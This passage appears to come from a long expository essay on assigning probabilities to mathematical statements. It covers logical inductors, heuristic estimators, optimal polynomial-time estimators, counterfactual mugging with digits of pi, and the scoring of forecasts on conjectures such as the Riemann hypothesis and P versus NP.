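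We also cannot ask the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It does not help Savage's bettor decide whether a digit is worth computing.

Conditional probabilities can also go wrong early on. If the market's prices don't yet reflect the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B, it might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01. The probability of A given B would then be 12, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. There is also no guarantee about questions that ask what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could give a sensible answer about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. A logical inductor may also give sensible answers while the proof is still a long way off, but nobody has proved that it will.

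### Would two logical inductors agree?

Two logical inductors can price the same digit differently for a while, and they can disagree forever along an endless list of provable and disprovable statements. Averaging their prices may not give a logical inductor. An online post, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, gives an example with two markets, one of which withstands stronger traders than the other. The weaker market prices self-referential sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" near 50 cents. The stronger market can compute which of these sentences are true, and prices the true ones near a dollar and the false ones near zero. The average price is then near 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader can exploit it by buying at 75 and selling at 25.

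If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, different markets can give it different prices even in the limit. For example, we can steer the limiting price to 30 cents by adding a trader with a very large budget who buys below 30 cents and sells above it. If the price settled at 20 cents, the other traders would have to keep selling to this one, and would lose 80 cents a share in any world where the statement was true. If it settled at 40 cents, they would have to keep buying, and would lose 40 cents a share in any world where it was false. Neither can go on indefinitely, because the other traders together can lose only two dollars. The same method works for other prices strictly between zero and one dollar.

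The price is therefore not objective in the way that Wu wanted the probability of an election result to be. All logical inductors pass the same test, but the test doesn't determine the price. A weaker kind of agreement may still hold. *Universal inductors* describes a related kind of market, whose prices form a probability distribution every day, not only in the limit. It leaves open whether the limiting probabilities in two such markets always stay within a constant factor of each other.

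### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

Number theorists often estimate things they can't prove, without simulating a market. Take the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. How many such pairs are there below N? In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), the estimate goes as follows:

1. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
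2. The same is true of x + 2.
3. We don't know how the two events are related, so we presume they are independent and multiply. The probability that both are prime is then about 1/ln² N.
4. There are N numbers to choose from, so we expect about N/ln² N pairs.

For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8, and the estimate is 5,239 pairs.

The presumption holds only until someone notices a connection. An obvious one here is that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other small primes lower the estimate. If divisibility of x and of x + 2 by 3 were independent, the probability that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact, 3 divides neither only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has a probability of 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The factors for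 all the odd primes multiply to about 0.660, so with the doubling, the estimate rises by about 32%.

The corrected formula still gives too low a figure for a million, because it uses 1/ln N, the density of primes near N, and smaller numbers are prime more often. We can allow for that by letting the density vary with x.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 5,239 |
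| Corrected for shared divisors | 6,917 |
| Also letting the density vary | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The formula N/ln² N grows without limit. If we also assume that different pairs are independent, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

That should make us suspicious, because the same steps also predict, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability measures only the uncertainty we would have if the primes really were scattered at random. For instance, the corrected estimate for twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6 pairs. There are four, and random scattering would produce four or more about 7% of the time. The probability leaves out the risk that somebody will notice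 a new connection that overturns the whole estimate.

The method can also give an intermediate probability to a single fixed statement. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns a message into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit message give a string of 256 zeros? If we presume independence throughout the procedure, each message does so with a probability of 2^(−256). There are 2²⁵⁶ messages, so the probability that at least one does is

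1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256) ≈ 0.63.

The 63% comes from the structure of SHA-256 and the presumption that we haven't missed any connections in it. No one had to draw SHA-256 from a collection of similar procedures to get this number.

Christiano and colleagues guess that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than three quarters of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal theory it is hard to tell how easily one could also argue for false conclusions.

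### Heuristic estimators

To supply that theory, Christiano and colleagues look for a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a statement or quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, but it always gives a number, even when the arguments don't include a valid proof.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes six properties for a heuristic estimator. It should estimate a written-out constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Its estimates should agree with any proof it is given. They shouldn't change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when arguments are repeated or reordered. The estimator should also presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument connects them.

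These requirements are modest, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met them all. For example, one estimator takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose we can prove only that A and B are each either 0 or 1. Exactly one of the four possible combinations holds, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But we can prove only that each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each combination one half, and the total is 2.

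Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise it to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

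The first proof therefore moved the estimate further from the truth. This doesn't mean the estimator is faulty, since even a valid argument can mislead if it concerns an unusual case. But the estimator must not expect the proof to move its estimate in a particular direction. Before seeing the first proof, it should predict that its estimate afterwards will be 90. Logical inductors have a similar property over long lists.

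The example takes its most important number as given. If all ten values of a digit are equally likely, the average is 4.5 and the probability of a 7 is one tenth, but independence alone doesn't make them equally likely. Christiano and colleagues treat equal likelihood as a reasonable belief for someone who knows nothing more.

The principle is also hard to turn into a useful test, because a program could pass by recognising questions about its own estimates and copying the required answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore try another test, which requires the errors to average zero over a distribution of mathematical expressions. This distribution is an ensemble, so somebody has to choose it.

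Even then, the requirement can be too demanding for an efficient program. In one of their two test problems, the task is to estimate the average product of several random quantities that follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, with errors that are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They prove that meeting this requirement with a linear combination of the predictors is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Approximate versions are sometimes feasible.

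### The best efficient guess

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with the ensemble instead. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime. Ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, as with 8,051, raises the probability to

0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%.

At those odds the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. (You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

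Kosoy's theory evaluates a rule by its answers to many questions, rather than evaluating a single answer. For each size k, it requires a distribution over yes-or-no questions. An *estimator* is a program that assigns each question a number P, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of k. Its error on a question is (P − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is *optimal* if no other estimator has an average error smaller by more than a negligible amount.

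To apply this to π, we can draw a k-digit position at random and ask whether the decimal there is 7. It takes only k digits to write down the position, but the known ways of calculating the decimal take a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the position itself, roughly 10^k. An efficient program therefore can't calculate the answer when k is large. If a tenth of the decimals are 7s, a program that always answers 0.1 has an average error of

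0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and always answering 0.07 gives 0.0909. So 0.1 is the best constant answer, but nobody has ruled out an efficient program that does better by using the position. Kosoy does prove a result of this kind, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, always answering one half is optimal for certain questions from cryptography.

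The licence plate is a poor example of the formal theory. Rabin's test is efficient and almost never wrong, so an optimal estimator for primes would give nearly every number a probability close to 0 or 1. The 22% is right for someone doing mental arithmetic, who is much more limited than the programs in the definition.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, about 30% of the questions given an estimate near 0.3 have the answer yes. The estimates for two mutually exclusive answers add up to the estimate that one or the other is correct, and a similar rule holds for conditional probabilities. Any two optimal estimators for the same distribution also give nearly the same estimates on average, which is more agreement than logical inductors guarantee.

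Finding an optimal estimator is harder. Kosoy proves that, for one definition of "negligible", one always exists if the program receives a short hint for each size k. But the hint is the best short program for that size, and the theorem doesn't give a way to find it. A second theorem gives a method that works if we can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. We try every short program on these examples and keep the one with the smallest error. There seems to be no known way to generate such examples for decimals of π at k-digit positions.

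The distribution is a modelling choice, and changing it can change the probability. Suppose the car's owner tossed a coin to choose the plate, using a random prime for heads and a product of two large primes for tails. Someone who can check only for small factors should then say 50% instead of 22%. The theory works equally well with either distribution. It doesn't require a physical random process like the wheel spin in Albrecht and Phillips's reply to Carroll, but someone still has to specify which questions the estimator should expect.

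Even after we choose a distribution, the theory doesn't determine the answer to any single question. We could alter the program for π so that it outputs 0.99 at one particular position of each length. Because there are 9 × 10^(k−1) positions of length k, this would hardly affect the average error, and an optimal program would remain optimal. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since one can still do badly on a particular day, such as the 23rd.

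Kosoy also doubts that it makes sense to assign a probability to a statement like "there are no odd perfect numbers". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) We can settle a bet on 7614829 in a predictable time, but we may never settle one on odd perfect numbers. Kosoy's theory therefore gives no probability for many of the conjectures to which the presumption of independence assigns one.

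### Possibilities that may turn out to be contradictory

*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) proposes a method that needs no distribution over questions. It spreads credence over finite descriptions, devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, that may turn out to be contradictory, like the impossible worlds discussed earlier. Each description specifies which kinds of things exist and how they are related, up to a fixed depth. The depth is the number of nested uses of "every" and "some". "Every number has a smaller one" has depth two, because it means that for every x there is some m smaller than x.

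A reasonable reasoner in Huang's sense gives some credence to a self-contradictory description until it discovers the contradiction, which can take a lot of work. Two logically equivalent statements can therefore have different probabilities. Huang regards this as necessary, because a reasoner that always gave them the same probability would need a complete theorem prover. Huang proposes that a program could learn its credences by playing a game against itself about which descriptions are consistent, much as programs have learned chess and Go.

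The difficulty is the number of descriptions. Take a language whose only relation is "is less than", and a depth of two. A first object x is either less than itself or not. A second object can be related to x and to itself in eight ways, and for each way, such an object either exists or doesn't. That makes 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of x. A full description specifies whether each kind exists, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, descriptions. Greater depths have far more. Huang presents the proposal as a thought experiment. One suggested remedy is to treat some combinations of properties as indistinguishable, which reduces the number of descriptions, but the program can then no longer prove everything that is provable.

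## Using and checking a probability for a mathematical statement

Suppose somebody offers $10 for correctly guessing whether a distant digit of π is odd or even. A person with a credence of one half in each can guess at once, which is worth $5 on average, or work out the digit first and be sure of the $10. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $5. Savage complained that the standard theory does not allow for this choice.

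A guess about a future coin toss is also worth $5, but no calculation the person could carry out will improve on it. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, lifting the hand is worth up to $5. A digit is like the hidden coin in that the person can find out the answer before betting.

The value of a calculation depends on the person's credence beforehand. Suppose the $10 is for correctly guessing whether 8,051 is prime. Someone who knows only the number's size gives "prime" a probability of 1/9, guesses "not prime" and expects $8.89, so factoring the number is worth at most $1.11. After ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, they raise that probability to 5/12. A guess is then worth $5.83, and factoring is worth up to $4.17. But checking those three factors is worth nothing unless they go on to finish factoring the number, because "not prime" remains the best guess whatever the checks show.

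Researchers make similar choices about how to spend their time. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, quote the computer scientist András Salamon, who thinks the answer is no but aims to spend one working day in ten on what would follow if it were yes.

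### A hundred bets on one digit

According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems before 2026 that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Each theorem was in effect a bet on the same statement, because a refutation would have made all of them useless at once.

Bets on one statement are riskier than bets on many. A person who makes a hundred even bets on separate coin tosses expects 50 wins, with a standard deviation of

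√(100 × ½ × ½) = 5.

A person who makes a hundred bets that the same unknown digit is even will win all of them or none. The expected number of wins is still 50, but the standard deviation is also 50.

A hundred bets on a single coin toss also have a standard deviation of 50. A hundred bets on digits at unrelated positions have a standard deviation of about 5, as long as nobody can predict the digits. So the risk depends on how many separate unknowns there are, whether they are physical or mathematical.

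The single toss and the single digit differ only when we consider other ways the world could have gone. A bettor wins all hundred bets on next month's toss in about half of Wu's universes near ours and loses them all in the rest. Bets on the digit have the same result in every universe. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about their own money.

It might make a difference if the many-worlds theory is true. Someone who accepts the theory thinks that a photon meeting a half-silvered mirror both passes through and bounces off, in different branches. After the photon meets the mirror, but before they look at the detector, they are unsure only which branch they are in. Philosophers call this *indexical uncertainty*.

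A post on an online forum considers a device that has a one-half probability of destroying the Earth and otherwise does nothing. If the outcome depends on a photon, the Earth survives in branches with half of the total weight. If it depends on an unknown digit, the Earth survives in every branch or in none. The author would prefer the photon, because destroying every branch seems much more than twice as bad as destroying half of them.

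A reader replied that the preference disappears if the device kicks a puppy instead, which suggests that it comes from wanting humanity to survive somewhere. A person can have this preference and still give both devices a probability of one half, because the preference concerns how bad the outcomes are.

The same comparison includes Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who goes to sleep on Sunday before somebody tosses a coin. She wakes on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. The question is what credence she should have in heads when she wakes. If both results are real, one of the three awakenings follows heads, which suggests one third. If the parity of a digit replaces the coin, only one result is real, which suggests she should stay at one half. But if she repeats the experiment many times with an unrelated digit each time, about a third of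 her awakenings will follow the parity that stands for heads, just as with coins. The contrast therefore seems to come from using a single digit rather than from the digit being mathematical.

### Paying up because a digit is even

A harder case is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and you have to decide whether to pay.

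Before the toss, you would gladly have promised to pay, since the promise was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

After tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. People who would pay anyway say you should do whatever you would have wanted to commit to in advance.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal of π. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for $100. It says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, provided you are someone who pays when the digit is even.

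The argument for treating the digit like the coin also starts with a decision made in advance. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines that you can't calculate the digit yourself but have to write a program that can, and that will play on your behalf. You have to decide now whether the program will pay. If your credence that the digit is odd is one half, writing a program that pays is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so you should write one that pays. If the program later proves that the digit is even, it still has to pay, even though an odd digit is by then as plainly impossible as 2 + 2 = 5.

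One reader of that essay doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty are very different. Suppose an ordinary fact is locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer.

The main objection is that it's unclear what Omega has to predict. For the coin, Omega can run a simulation of you, tell it "tails" and see whether it pays. But if you would calculate the digit, the simulation will too, and it will find the true one. Suppose your rule is to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If it is even, you refuse and keep your $100. If it is odd, the simulation pays, so you collect $10,000. You do well either way, but only because Omega has predicted what you do when the digit is odd, when the bargain was about what you would do if it were even.

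*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that Omega should edit the simulation, replacing the part that calculates the digit's parity with the answer "even" and leaving the rest unchanged. Your rule then outputs a refusal to pay, and you get nothing.

Readers objected that the result may depend on how Omega does the editing. If 3 × 3 were 8, the multiplication method taught in school would give 38 for 13 × 3, but someone who multiplies in binary never uses 3 × 3 as a step. The essay's author replied that a remote digit of π is separate enough from the rest of a person's knowledge to change by itself, unlike the fact that 1 is odd. Another suggestion is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if it is even, you pay" and "if it is even, you refuse" are both true in classical logic, but one may have a much shorter proof from your program alone. This could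 fail if there is a short proof that the digit is odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to rate inconsistent theories by how many consistency conditions they satisfy. That attempt also ran into trouble when Omega had to work out what someone would do if a digit were different.

In an easy version of the problem, Omega asks only what you would do if somebody *told* you that the digit was even and you couldn't check. That question has a definite answer, so the same choice is right for the digit and the coin. If you can check, then as far as I can see, any definite answer depends on how Omega works.

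### Scoring a forecast

Yuan asks how to judge whether an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements is reasonable. One way is to wait until mathematicians settle the statements and then score the forecasts. A common score is the squared error, (P − c)², which Kosoy uses. Here P is now the forecast and c is again 1 or 0, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if someone proves the statement | Score if someone refutes it |
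|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

Forecasters do best by this score, on their own expectations, if they report their real credences. For someone whose credence is 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives an expected score of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

Claiming to be certain gives 0.10, and retreating to one half gives 0.25.

The first fifty decimals of π contain four 7s. Someone who gave "this digit is 7" a probability of 0.1 every time would have an average score of

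(4 × 0.81 + 46 × 0.01) ÷ 50 = 0.074.

Always answering 0 scores 0.08, and always answering one half scores 0.25. Each of the fifty statements was true or false all along, but 0.1 was a better forecast than 0 or one half. The physical probabilities would have scored a perfect 0, but nobody can report them without knowing the digits.

A single score, like a single degree of incoherence, can rank a lucky guess above a careful forecast. To tell the two apart, we need many forecasts written down before anyone knew the answers, but these are rare for famous conjectures. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) notes that there is little data on the odds people give to problems other than P versus NP.

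### The Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication

In 1859 Riemann wrote of what is now called the Riemann hypothesis that "it is very probable that all roots are real". He added that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief, unsuccessful attempts. Aaronson (2026) quotes the passage in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the day Alpöge announced the proof, which he had found with the help of AI. Riemann gave no number, but if we read "very probable" as 0.9, his Brier score is 0.01.

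In December 2024, 63 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined probability of 92% for the question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, conditional on the matter being settled by 2100. If the hypothesis is proved true, the squared error of this forecast will be 0.0064.

The forecasters had good reasons to be confident. Aaronson explains that, under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n stays about as close to its expected value as it would if each whole number x were independently prime with probability 1/ln x. The presumption of independence therefore predicts that the hypothesis is true. Yates says that everyone believed it, though a commenter on *Guess Which Way?* (2024) recalled that some experts took seriously the possibility that it was false.

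Expectations about matrix multiplication were less accurate. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A forecast of 0.9 for "the exponent is 2" scores 0.81.

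Someone who gave 0.9 to both statements would have an average score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving 0.5 to both. But two cases can't show that this person was overconfident. If 0.9 was the right credence for each statement and the two questions are unrelated, there was still a 19% chance that at least one would be false.

Other expectations failed in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The result went against the consensus among mathematicians, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the method a week later to refute another major conjecture. In July, Alpöge used an AI model to find a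 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions are reversible. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, so the conjecture could still be true in lower dimensions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

### Polls and markets

P versus NP has the best record of opinion. William Gasarch has polled researchers about it three times:

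| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

As a share of all respondents, support for P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%, which *Guess Which Way?* takes as a sign of growing confidence. But the last column hardly changes. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know, while in 2019 everyone picked a side. By then, Gasarch had switched from email to an online form, and he suspects this discouraged unusual answers.

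The percentages also count people, so they aren't probabilities. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6 in P ≠ NP, all of them might vote for it. Lance Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to those who think Elvis is still alive. Dmytro Taranovsky agreed with the majority but saw "substantial uncertainty". Their answers each count as one vote for P ≠ NP. Among people known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) still described the question as open on 30 November, so nobody can score these opinions yet.

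Forecasts of when a proof will appear are easier to find, but they concern an event, and people can be right about a statement but wrong about the date of its proof. In October 2025, traders in the small market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the probability of "no proof" at 86%. The market's rules require a peer-reviewed proof in a prestigious journal, so Alpöge's announcement did not immediately resolve the market.

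### Which conjectures get settled

Gasarch also asked people who believe P ≠ NP to imagine three experts telling them that somebody has resolved the question, without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 would still guess P ≠ NP, but 17 would switch to P = NP. Switching can make sense because many people think a proof of P ≠ NP is far off, while a clever algorithm showing that P = NP could be found at any time.

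Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP, or odds of 19 to 1, and thinks a sudden resolution is ten times as likely if P = NP. If they hear that the problem has suddenly been resolved, but not which way, their odds should fall to 1.9 to 1, a credence of about 0.66.

This matters for any record of forecasts, because we can score only the statements that somebody has settled. If false conjectures are easier to refute than true ones are to prove, refutations will be too common in the record, and forecasters will look more overconfident than they are. The reverse is also possible. The Metaculus figure had the same complication, since 92% was a probability given that somebody settled the hypothesis. A forecaster with a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis, who expected a proof by 2100 with probability 0.4 if it was true and a refutation with probability 0.8 if it was false, should have answered

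0.95 × 0.4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.90.

News reports add another bias, since the refutation of a famous conjecture is more surprising than a proof that everyone expected. Claimed resolutions are not a fair sample either. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) counts 116 for P versus NP, of which 62 are for "equal" and 49 for "not equal", almost the opposite of the polls. It suggests that this is because finding one algorithm that works seems easier than ruling out infinitely many.

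Larger collections help, but those from 2026 don't separate true conjectures from false ones. *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved by September, but counts proofs, disproofs and other solutions together. In October OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The number of refuted conjectures may be higher, because a general argument can also refute one. The 372 problems may also not be typical of those OpenAI tried, since more than nine tenths stayed unsolved.

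*Lean 4 Formalization Difficulty Assessment* includes a list, from May 2026 or earlier, of 185 conjectures. Mathematicians had proved 58 of them and refuted 24, and 103 were open. Someone who had given each of the 82 settled conjectures a probability of 0.9 would have an average squared error of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 from always giving 0.5. Giving each a probability of 0.7 would lower the error to 0.207, but we can pick that number only because we know how the conjectures turned out.

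The list also groups the conjectures by how hard they are to state in Lean. In the two easiest groups, 20 of the 34 settled conjectures (59%) were true, compared with 24 of 29 (83%) in the two hardest. A forecaster could therefore start from 59% or 83%, depending on which groups seem more relevant. The share of true conjectures may be different among the 103 open ones, since no one has yet proved or refuted them.
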